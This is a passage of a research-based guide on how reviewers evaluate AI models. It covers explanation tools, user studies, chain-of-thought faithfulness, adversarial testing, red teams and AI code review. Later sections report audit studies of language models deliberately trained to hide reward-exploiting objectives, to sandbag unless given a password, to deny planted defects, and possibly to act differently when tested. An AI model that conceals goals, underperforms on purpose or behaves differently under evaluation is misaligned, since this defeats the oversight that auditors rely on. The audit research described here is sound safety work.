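The first and last rows are the most useful for a reviewer to compare. On dog photographs, the map came almost as close to marking only the tag when the model ignored the tag (0.73) as when the model relied on it (0.76). With the plain gradient, the score was higher for the model that ignored the tag (0.76) than for the model that relied on it (0.71). A bright tag on a heat map is therefore poor evidence of a shortcut unless the reviewer also knows what a normal model's map looks like.

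The paper concludes from the second row that heat maps don't reveal a tag nobody suspects. The figures alone don't establish this, because 0.39 is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, which means the two models' maps of untagged images did differ. But a reviewer usually has only one model, and so has no second map to compare. Even a reviewer who noticed a difference would have to guess that it came from a tag that is absent from the picture.

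Concept activation detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but not on the blur. When they tested only legitimate concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, they found no statistically significant difference between normal and shortcut models. They also tried a method that doesn't require a list of concepts, because it cuts images into segments and treats each as a possible concept. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

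For every signal, the rankings of training examples contained more images with the signal when the model relied on it. A reviewer can see this only by starting from an image that contains the signal. A common way to judge such a ranking is by the share of top training examples that belong to the same class as the test image. This share rose in the shortcut models, so their rankings looked better even though the models were worse. It rose because the signal marked a single class in training, and a model that relied on the signal would retrieve images of that class.

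### The blinded study of 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend models for identifying dog breeds, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The participants included 30 machine learning researchers and 52 people with no familiarity with the field. The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups and told only one group about possible shortcuts. The explanations came from SmoothGrad, TCAV or a ranking of training examples. In a control condition, participants saw only the predictions.

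| Explanation | Not told, normal model | Not told, shortcut model | Told, normal model | Told, shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

*Median ratings*

Participants did not clearly reject the shortcut model with any of the tools when they had not been warned about shortcuts. Explanations only lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. The training examples lowered the normal model's rating just as much, so they did not help people tell the two models apart.

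Among the participants who knew about possible shortcuts, only those who used TCAV rejected the shortcut model, giving it a median rating of 2. The researchers limit this result to visible signals. TCAV may have worked better because it shows a score next to the shortcut's name, whereas people have to interpret a heat map themselves. Its advantage is smaller than this result suggests, though, because ratings of the normal and shortcut models differed by one point with both SmoothGrad and TCAV.

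The warning alone did not help. Participants who were warned about shortcuts but saw only predictions gave the shortcut model a median rating of 4, one point higher than the normal model.

### What people rely on when they reject a model

An earlier experiment helps explain these ratings. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and heat maps, and rated the model on the same five-point scale.

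| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

*Median ratings*

Most participants noticed that the background model's heat maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. Participants rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, overwhelmingly because its breed predictions were wrong. They gave the same reason for rejecting a model whose final layer the researchers had reset to random values.

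Judging a model by its predictions is sensible when they are visibly wrong, but it fails when the model gives the right answer for the wrong reason, which explanation tools should help reveal. Adebayo and colleagues point out that the familiar task may have encouraged people to judge by predictions. People who cannot recognise the right answer themselves might pay more attention to the heat maps.

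Some heat maps also deserve little attention. When the researchers reset the upper layers of an image network to random values, guided backpropagation and several related methods still produced nearly the same maps. If a map barely changes when part of the network is randomized, it can't be evidence that this part works. The tools also failed to expose wrong labels, because the map for a mislabelled training image looked much like one from a model that had learned the right label.

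### How data scientists misread the charts

Reviewers with machine learning experience may still misread these tools. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The exercise included six problems, most of which the researchers had built into the data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made the predictions jump at 38.

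Each participant used either SHAP or a generalized additive model (GAM), which is simple enough that users can plot the effect of each input directly. Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any mention of confusion or suspicion. Four of the 11 questioned the jump at 38. One participant accepted it, saying "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

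Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs, so that the least important ones appeared to matter most. They were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but they rated it no less ready for use and were no more likely to express suspicion in writing. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model favourably for deployment.

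Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe the score on a chart that explained a single prediction, and only 1.9% could do so for a chart that summarised the whole model. About half did not understand the charts at all, and many of them thought the scores were the model's predictions. Participants with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Participants also read the GAM charts more accurately than the SHAP charts.

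A review leader can check for this problem by asking reviewers to write one sentence about what the score on the chart measures before they interpret the chart. The leader can also shuffle a few explanations and see who objects. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a similar test where researchers mismatched the inputs and their scores in 10 cases without telling the clinicians. The leader should tell reviewers afterwards and remove the shuffled charts from the evidence.

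### Clinicians and a biased model

The strongest evidence from professionals concerns single diagnoses. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states written cases of acute respiratory failure, with test results and chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinicians assessed pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as possible diagnoses. They were right 73% of the time in two cases without AI, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet. Six further cases came with an AI model's predictions, and the researchers randomly determined whether the clinicians also saw explanations.

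According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some of the models were systematically biased, and their explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians' accuracy still fell substantially with these models, and the explanations did not restore it. The clinicians knew enough medicine to see that bone density does not diagnose pneumonia, but they may not have known that a highlighted bone was a sign of a faulty model, or they may have paid little attention to the image.

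Another experiment separated the benefit of a prediction from that of its explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of such studies, describes how 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, and then with SmoothGrad explanation maps added. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions. Adding the maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. The surgeons always saw the maps last, so the gain could have come from more time with the task.

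### The written reasoning of language models

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which is known as chain of thought. The model generates this reasoning the same way it generates any other text, and no separate tool derives it from the model's internal values. It therefore isn't necessarily a record of how the model reached its answer, though reviewers may read it as one. An explanation is faithful if it reports what drove the output.

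Researchers often test faithfulness with hints, using a procedure that *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes. They first ask a multiple-choice question and note the model's answer. They then ask it again with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is an option the model didn't choose the first time. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. If hints change 50 answers out of 100 and the reasoning mentions the hint in 20 of those 50, the model scores 40%. The 50 unchanged answers don't count toward the score.

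The same work argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so a low score does not necessarily show that the reasoning is unfaithful. A written explanation may leave out one influence and still describe others correctly. The check can also give too high a score, because a model may mention the hint in a final comparison even though the hint did not affect its reasoning. The experiments used small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest models.

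Even if the rest of the reasoning is faithful, a reviewer who reads it to find out why the model chose B will not learn about the professor. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews work that treats monitorability as a separate property from faithfulness. A model's reasoning can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits a key factor, and model families differ sharply in how often this happens.

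Another test is to cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake or reword it, and check whether the answer changes. If a serious mistake leaves the answer the same, the answer probably did not depend on that step. According to *Lie to Me*, faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a good result on arithmetic is weak evidence that the reasoning is faithful when the model gives medical advice.

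*Lie to Me* cites a test in which three models trained to reason at length before answering (QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1) were substantially more faithful than comparable models without that training. All three are now old, and the test used only one set of questions and only hints that invited the model to agree with someone. Xiong and colleagues found that a model's draft reasoning may be more faithful than its visible answer. A reviewer should therefore ask the developer for the drafts and use them to identify possible problems, but not to clear a model, because the drafts may omit an influence that matters.

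### When explanations help

Explanations have exposed shortcuts in some studies. In a demonstration of LIME by Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier had learned to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. The explanations highlighted the snow, and participants gave the classifier's reliance on it as a reason not to trust the model. The participants saw several images in which the shortcut was present and easy to recognise.

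Bracamonte, Hidano and Kiyomoto, in *Effect of Errors on the Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (2022), found that people could notice an error that nobody had pointed out. Online workers judged a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 89% accuracy. Each participant saw four reviews in which LIME had highlighted the most important words. Some participants saw explanations in which the word "recommend" counted towards a negative rating in all four reviews, while others saw explanations with unrelated errors.

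The 289 participants in the first experiment were less willing to recommend the model when the explanations repeated the same error. In a second experiment, 277 people chose between this model and one with 87% accuracy. Fewer chose the more accurate model when its explanations showed this pattern. More participants also cited the highlighted words as a reason for their judgement.

This result conflicts with the blinded study less than it seems to. The researchers picked the examples by hand, so every one contained the error, and anyone who reads English can see that "recommend" is usually praise. In a random sample of reviews, the word might appear once or not at all. The experiment shows that ordinary people can recognise a shortcut when several explanations in a row point to the same easily understood feature. Review leaders can therefore group explanations that share a highlighted word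 or object, instead of showing them one at a time in random order.

Explanations also help when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI system. When the task was hard, explanations that made checking easier reduced people's reliance on wrong answers. *In Search of Verifiability*, by Fok and Weld, argues more generally that an explanation is useful to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer.

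This account fits much of the evidence. A person can follow a suggested path through a maze and see whether it hits a wall. People can use a cited source in a similar way if they open it, as in the experiments that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. A radiologist can't use a bright patch over a lung to check a diagnosis this way, because the patch would look much the same whether the diagnosis was right or wrong.

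Readers of a favourable study should check whether the participants ever saw wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the advice in the experiment was always correct, so participants could have become more accurate simply by agreeing with the system more often. Satisfaction is an equally weak measure. In one experiment covered by the medical imaging review, 118 people without medical expertise evaluated counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the model to give another answer. They rated these explanations higher for understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the ratings don't show that they would have caught more errors.

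### A procedure for a suspected shortcut

A reviewer who can easily change the suspected feature and run the model again may not need an explanation tool. The tools are more useful for choosing among several suspected features, or for finding possible ones in thousands of images. The following procedure uses the hospital-tag case.

1. **State the suspected shortcut.** The reviewer names one feature and one class, for example "the printed code makes the model output 'pneumonia'". She also writes down what result would count against this.

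2. **Choose inputs that contain it.** She picks images with the code, including some from healthy patients, and asks for the heat map of the "pneumonia" score. With concept activation, she tests "printed code" as a concept for the same class. With a ranking of training examples, she starts from an image that has the code. A tool that she runs only on clinic images, which have no code, will probably not reveal the problem.

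3. **Compare with a model known to be sound.** The developers could train a second model on images with the corners cropped, and confirm that adding the code almost never changes its answers. If both models' heat maps highlight the code, the highlight is not evidence of a shortcut. The reviewer should also make sure that the tool can show this kind of shortcut at all. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) does this by planting a known shortcut in a model and comparing how well different tools reveal it. If a tool does not reveal a planted code, its silence about the real model means nothing.

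4. **Change the input.** She takes 200 clinic images that the model labelled as healthy, pastes the code into each and counts how many become "pneumonia". If 190 do, the spurious score is 0.95. Pasting an unrelated mark of the same size into the same images shows whether any edit would have had this effect. The number of changed answers goes into the review record, along with the heat maps.

If the heat map and the last test disagree, the reviewer should go by the test. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) describes a model that detected tennis rackets. When the researchers hid the people in photographs that showed both a person and a racket, the model changed its answer about the racket 63% of the time. Yet one heat map could easily have led a reviewer to conclude that the model ignored the player.

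## Testing the model adversarially

In adversarial testing, reviewers search for inputs on which the model fails. Pasting the hospital's code into images of healthy lungs is a small example. The search counteracts both causes of misses. A reviewer who asks "does this look right?" can usually find reasons to say yes, but one whose job is to make the model fail has to try cases that could prove her wrong, which most of Wason's students did not do. The search also finds failures that nobody on the team had imagined, and that were therefore missing from the reviewers' briefing.

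Most experiments on these methods count the failures that testers find, which doesn't show how many bad models reviewers would reject. Blind audits, in which investigators look for a defect planted in a model, come closer to measuring that.

### Tests organised by capability

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduces CheckList, a method that borrows a practice from software testing. The tester starts with a table whose rows are capabilities the task needs, such as vocabulary, negation and the order of events, and whose columns are three types of test. The tester then tries to fill every cell with tests.

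The simplest adversarial test is a batch of easy inputs with known answers. For a model that labels airline reviews as positive, negative or neutral, the tester writes a template such as "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]" and lists words for each slot. Three negations, four verbs and five things give 60 sentences, including "I didn't love the food", and the model should label all of them negative. The model might get one right by luck, but probably not all 60.

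Ribeiro and colleagues ran tests like these on commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in late 2019. All three services failed at least 90% of the time on sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". Those versions are long out of date, but the same method can be used on newer ones.

A model can also fail a test because the tester made a mistake. Two research models failed 94.6% and 81.8% of the tests with plainly neutral sentences because their training data had only positive and negative labels. Reviewers should therefore check that the model was meant to do what they are testing.

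In the user study, 18 people with experience of language software spent two hours testing a model that predicted whether two questions meant the same thing. They worked in three groups of six.

| Average per participant | No guidance | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Inputs per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
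| Problems worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list alone brought most of the gain. When participants also had templates, they produced about forty times as many inputs per test but found less than one extra problem each, a difference that could be chance in groups this small. Participants rated the severity of the problems they found, but a new rater arrived at nearly the same totals.

This seems to conflict with Braz and colleagues' finding that a security checklist brought no significant further gain. A likely reason for the difference is that their reviewers already knew what kind of flaw to look for, whereas CheckList's list included kinds that people working unaided had not considered.

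The team behind Microsoft's service also tried the method for about five hours. The team already had its own tests for negation, but it still found many bugs it hadn't known about. Nobody measured what the team would have found in another five hours of its usual testing.

### Changes that should not affect the answer

CheckList's second type of test, the invariance test, takes a real input, changes something irrelevant and checks whether the answer stays the same. For example, a tester replaces "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet that asks an airline to be the first to fly there. Google's service changed its answer on 20.8% of tweets after such swaps, counting only cases where its confidence also moved by more than 0.1.

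Because an invariance test compares the model with itself, it needs no reference answer, which helps engineers who lack an "oracle".

A model that gives the same answer to everything passes every invariance test. Testers therefore also need CheckList's third type of test, which uses changes that should move the answer in a known direction. Adding an insult such as "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its score more positive, but it raised the score from Google's service by more than 0.1 on 34.6% of tweets. In the hospital-tag case, replacing healthy lungs with diseased ones while leaving the corner unchanged should change the diagnosis.

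The tester has to know which changes to an input shouldn't affect the correct output, and this depends on the task. Swapping two cities doesn't affect whether a tweet is friendly, but it does affect the correct fare estimate. Mirroring a photograph of a dog is harmless, but mirroring a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side.

### Automated search for failing inputs

People write tests slowly and run out of ideas. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, therefore had a language model propose the tests. Their tool, AdaTest, works in a loop:

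1. The tester starts a topic, such as negation, with a few tests that the model may well pass.
2. A language model (GPT-3 in the paper) receives about seven of them and generates 25 to 150 similar ones.
3. The tool runs these on the model under test and puts the failures and near-failures first.
4. The tester reads only the top few, discards any with a wrong expected answer and keeps the valid ones.
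5. The kept tests go into the next request, which moves the suggestions towards the model's weak spots.

In one session, the tester began with "This is not good", which the model classified as not positive with full confidence. Its confidence that the text was positive rose to 0.28 for "I didn't think the pizza was any good", 0.60 for a similar sentence about Thai escargot, and 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

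Ten people with a background in machine learning used both AdaTest and CheckList, with eight minutes for each task. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. The researchers removed near-duplicates, but several sentences can still expose the same weakness, so the number of distinct weaknesses found may not have increased fivefold.

Another 24 people without technical training found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as when they made up inputs themselves. They always worked without AdaTest first, so practice may explain some of the gain. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could account for at most a factor of 2.5, which would still leave a fourfold improvement.

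The study also shows that a model can do well on tests of a topic and still have many undetected failures there. Microsoft's service had failed only 4% and 0% of earlier CheckList tests on two topics where AdaTest's users then found many failures. The service correctly labelled "I really liked this place" as positive but labelled "I really like this place" as neutral.

Fixing one failure can create another. One model labelled neutral statements about immigration as negative, so the researchers retrained it on the failed tests. It then mislabelled "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral. Reviewers should therefore search for new failures after every fix, using new tests.

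### Human red teams

A red team is a group of people who attack a system to test it. The organiser names a harm and gives each tester the role of a likely user. Before each attempt, the tester writes down what output would count as a failure. For a medical chatbot, one tester might play a parent who mentions in passing that a child has swallowed some of an adult's tablets. The chatbot fails if it does not advise the parent to get urgent help. Testers should also log the attempts that do not produce a failure, so that others can tell how hard they tried.

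Who is on the team affects what it finds. In Ribeiro and Lundberg's study, 24 non-experts, half progressive and half conservative, looked for acceptable political comments that a moderation model wrongly marked as toxic. They wrote some comments from their own point of view and others as someone from the opposite side. Additional raters from the side being represented then judged whether they could see themselves appropriately posting each comment. They said yes about twice as often to comments by genuine members of their side as to comments by role-players. A red team of engineers may therefore write unconvincing tests on behalf of patients or job applicants.

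Other methods can find problems that red teaming has missed. Ribeiro and Lundberg describe a model for matching text to videos that had been through several external red-team reviews. One short session with AdaTest revealed new problems, including gender bias.

### Failure reports from users

Users see inputs that testers never think of, and developers can ask them to describe failures in a sentence or two. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a model that was over 99% accurate at detecting whether a person in a photograph is wearing glasses. Online workers looked at photographs the model had got wrong and wrote 163 reports suggesting why.

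Ten practitioners then explored the reports with a tool called Deblinder, which places similar reports close together. They looked for a pattern, stated it as a hypothesis and tested it on new or edited photographs. Seven suspected that the model had trouble with glasses that had thin, clear or no rims, and five suspected that it had trouble with dark lenses. Only one suggested that the model confused eyebrows with frames.

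The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that practitioners found more with the reports than they would have without them. The researchers did retrain the model with about 670 extra images from the suspected groups. At almost every training set size, the retrained model did better than one given a similar number of ordinary extra images.

The testing step is essential because the reports contain only failures. Suppose 30 of 100 reports mention clear frames. If 30% of all people with glasses wear clear frames, the model may be no worse on them than on other glasses. One participant didn't realise that the reports covered only wrong answers, and could easily have concluded that the model was worse on clear frames.

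Users also have to notice a failure and have a reason to report it. Cabrera and colleagues imagine the detector at passport control, where travellers must take off their glasses. A traveller who is rejected despite not wearing glasses will complain, but one who gets through with glasses on has no reason to. The reports would therefore reveal the detector's false alarms much better than its misses.

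### The blind audit with four teams

A blind audit applies the idea of planted errors to a whole model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, which predict human ratings during RLHF. They gave it invented documents describing 52 such flaws, for example that reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, or to answers that put a country's population in brackets after its name. The model learned to add these details, which looked like harmless quirks in any single answer, and further training taught it to conceal why it did so.

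Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. Those three could examine the model's internal values and its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. This suggests that outside reviewers need more than chat access, but only one team was limited to prompts, so skill or luck could also explain the result. The training data also gave the other three teams an unusual advantage because it contained documents describing the flaws, which would not exist for a defect that arose by accident.

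The original model revealed something about the flaws in 1.2% of samples when the researchers had it write the user's next message instead of a reply, and in 11.4% when they had it complete a text about an assistant with strange habits. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 with somewhat different training, and both figures fell to nearly zero. They found an internal feature that became active when the model exploited a flaw, but no teams audited the new model, so nobody knows whether auditors could have used it to find the objective.

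The original audit could not measure false alarms because its only model was defective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also included sound models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team trained two models to underperform on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also prepared three sound models with distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

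The investigators spent 160 person-hours on the five models. They caught one of the two sandbagging models but wrongly flagged all three sound ones, so they were right about only one of the five. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they were right about two. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the hidden ability in both sandbagging models, but it sometimes raised the scores of sound models too.

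Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training to remove underperformance before a test, but not to detect which models were underperforming. They caution that they can't establish a detection rate from one team and so few models. Their opponents also designed the models to fool them, so accidental defects might be easier to find.

### Auditing agents

Human audits are expensive, and investigators can't repeat one after learning the answer. Developers have therefore built auditing agents, which are language models that prompt another model and analyze it with tools. In July 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that one such agent solved the four-team audit in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to stick with its first hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

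In a later and larger test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 kinds of defect in 56 models and trained the models not to admit them. Some defects, such as flattery, appeared in almost every conversation. Others appeared only in particular settings. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else.

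The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so newer agents may do better. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished each run with up to ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess named the defect.

| Agent's tools | Runs that named the defect |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion | about 35% |
| Chat and text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
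| Chat and results from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat and "honesty steering" of the model's internal values | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant. This method helped only when a second model wrote varied prompts for it. The agent never used text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. Honesty steering made the results worse because the steered models often reported faults they did not have, which led the agent to follow false leads.

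As with heat maps, investigators can fail to use good evidence from a tool. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A tool that reads the model's internal values pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents investigating the model kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

The success rates are generous because a run can count as successful despite nine wrong guesses, which a person would have to check. AuditBench also has no sound models, so it can't show how often an agent would report a defect in one. Success also depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. For the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a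 model with a real defect would resemble.

Repeating the audit helps less than you would expect from the average success rate. If every run had an independent 35.5% chance of success, at least one of three runs would find the defect about 73% of the time (1 − 0.645³). But the agent using ordinary chat found excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, and scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs on one type of model. Three more runs of the same kind would probably all miss the scepticism about regulation. A review leader should change the tools or the starting instructions between runs.

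### What the test plan has to allow for

**Tests reflect the biases of whoever designs them.** In the CheckList study, unaided participants left most capabilities untested. Automated tools have the same problem, because somebody writes their starting instructions. Petri's default instructions mostly concern opportunities for serious sabotage. When Sheshadri and colleagues' agent had Petri's results, it detected the tendency to give in to mistaken users more often than with chat alone (41 of 64 runs against 17), but it detected the animal welfare defect less often (37 against 60). Agents that read Petri's summaries also questioned the model about a third as often, and half of these agents used their questions to follow up Petri's suggestions.

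The test plan should name who proposed each group of tests and include at least two sources that worked separately, one of which should be people whom the model's errors would affect. Some testers should start before they see the list of known failures or any automated results.

**A failure count from chosen inputs is not a failure rate in use.** The rate in use depends on how common each type of input is:

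failure rate in use = sum over all types of (share of inputs × failure rate for that type)

One research model in the CheckList study correctly classified 91.5% of the sentences containing negation in an ordinary set of film reviews, but failed 74% of tests such as "I don't think, given my history with airplanes, that this is an amazing staff". If one customer message in a thousand had that form, these failures would add only 0.074 percentage points to the error rate (0.001 × 0.74).

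If testers find no failures in a random sample, they can put an upper limit on the failure rate, which they can't do with inputs they chose. They should therefore include a separate random sample from real use and report its result apart from the adversarial tests. For each failure found, they should record how common such inputs are and how much harm the error would do, since a rare error in a drug dose may matter more than a common one in a film review. If people will attack the model on purpose, as they do with spam filters, the frequency of these inputs can change within days, and one known failing input may be reason enough to delay the release.

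**A model may behave differently when it recognises a test.** Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that frontier models can do this. Artificial tests are easier to recognise, and automated audits often look artificial. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) scored Petri's coding audits on how hard they were to tell from real use. Giving the auditing tool real instructions, tool definitions and program code raised the average score from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which models cheated on the tasks did not change significantly, so the experiment gives no sign that models had cheated less because the audits were less realistic. It doesn't rule out that they would behave differently in an audit that was even harder to recognise.

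The plan should require testers to use the instructions, tools and kinds of data that the model will have in service, and to vary who the user appears to be. The model that flattered Anthropic researchers would have seemed fine to a tester who never posed as one. Reviewers should also compare test records with a sample of real use, first from a limited trial and then after release, because any difference in the model's behaviour is evidence that the tests missed something.

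## Adding an AI system as a second reviewer

A language model can read a long validation report or a 500-line program in minutes and list possible errors. A review leader using one has to decide whether it should work before, after or instead of the human reviewer. The order affects where the reviewer looks and whether her verdict counts as independent evidence.

If a human reviewer reads the AI system's comments first, she starts with a list of suspicious places. The list may include errors she would have overlooked, but it can also draw her attention away from the rest of the material, and her verdict is no longer independent. If she reviews first, the review leader gets two separate lists to compare, but the reviewer spends more time because she has to search everything herself and then check the AI system's comments.

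Developers' preferences are a poor guide to when an AI tool should give its review. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial of two versions of an AI review tool at WirelessCar, a Swedish company. One showed a complete review at the start, and the other answered only when asked. Developers generally preferred the first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. But in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that best protected them from wrong suggestions.

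Replacing the human reviewer is the riskiest option. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) concludes that language models would be unreliable without human oversight. It proposes that an AI system review every change and a responsible person decide which changes also need a human reviewer. If that person relies on the AI system's verdict, a change containing an error the system missed may never reach a human reviewer.

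### When developers start from an AI review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* tested the AI-first order. As described earlier, the AI review drew developers to the places it flagged and led them to report a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones. The researchers planted 48 faults in small Java and Python programs and asked developers, who averaged 11 years of programming experience, to review three programs each: one without help, one with a review by ChatGPT Plus (then running GPT-4), and one with a review that named every planted fault. The researchers had prepared that last review themselves but told developers it was automatic.

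Developers kept 89% of the problems that ChatGPT raised. But even the complete reviews saved no time, because developers still had to check each comment against the code.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, cite this experiment as a warning against trusting AI reviews too much. The experiment is better evidence about reviewers' attention than about serious errors. Only about 14 of the 48 planted faults affected what the programs did, and the rest were problems such as duplicated code and poor documentation. With only 14 such faults, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement in how many of them reviewers found. It also used GPT-4, which is several generations old.

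### OpenAI's CriticGPT experiment

OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to criticise code written by ChatGPT, and tested whether it could find bugs that paid human reviewers missed (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*).

The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractors could run a critic model on the altered code. The researchers asked them to check that the critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, but did not strictly enforce this. Contractors then rated critiques of the code, and the researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT through RLHF.

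CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors from the same pool who reviewed code without help. These contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up in manuals, and took a median of about fifty minutes per review. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their specialist knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. They think some people could surely have caught more bugs than the models.

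The models also reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. A critique with more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. The researchers could adjust this tradeoff by changing the length of CriticGPT's critiques, but did not know which balance was best.

In the team condition, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. They often deleted comments but less often added their own. The teams wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so the contractors' main contribution was removing false alarms. Nobody reviewed the code first and then saw the critique, so the experiment can't show whether an independent human review would have found more bugs.

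CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Contractors who read its critiques of these answers agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, and its critiques may have swayed the contractors.

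### One hundred errors in ten psychology papers

Newer systems are better at finding errors, but they still have trouble with missing information. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. He changed some passages and deleted others, such as an explanation of how the researchers had calculated their main measure. He ran the papers through language models and two commercial review tools between March and June 2026.

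| System | Planted errors caught | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 |

The table shows six of the eleven systems. Together, the eleven caught 93 errors, but they made about 3,600 comments, including duplicates. Litvak did not measure how many of the comments were false alarms. A team that used all eleven would have to sort through hundreds of comments per paper.

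All seven uncaught errors were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration and about reporting all measures and exclusions. Without them, a careful reader should ask whether the researchers tried several analyses and reported only the one that worked, but no system raised this question.

A validation report on the hospital-tag classifier could have the same kind of gap if it gave the 88% accuracy but no score for each hospital. The review leader could give the AI system a list of what the report must contain and ask it where each item appears. Litvak did not test this remedy.

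The figures are approximate because a language model decided whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak only spot-checked the errors. No human reviewers read the same papers, so the results don't show whether the systems did better or worse than people.

### False alarms in hardware code

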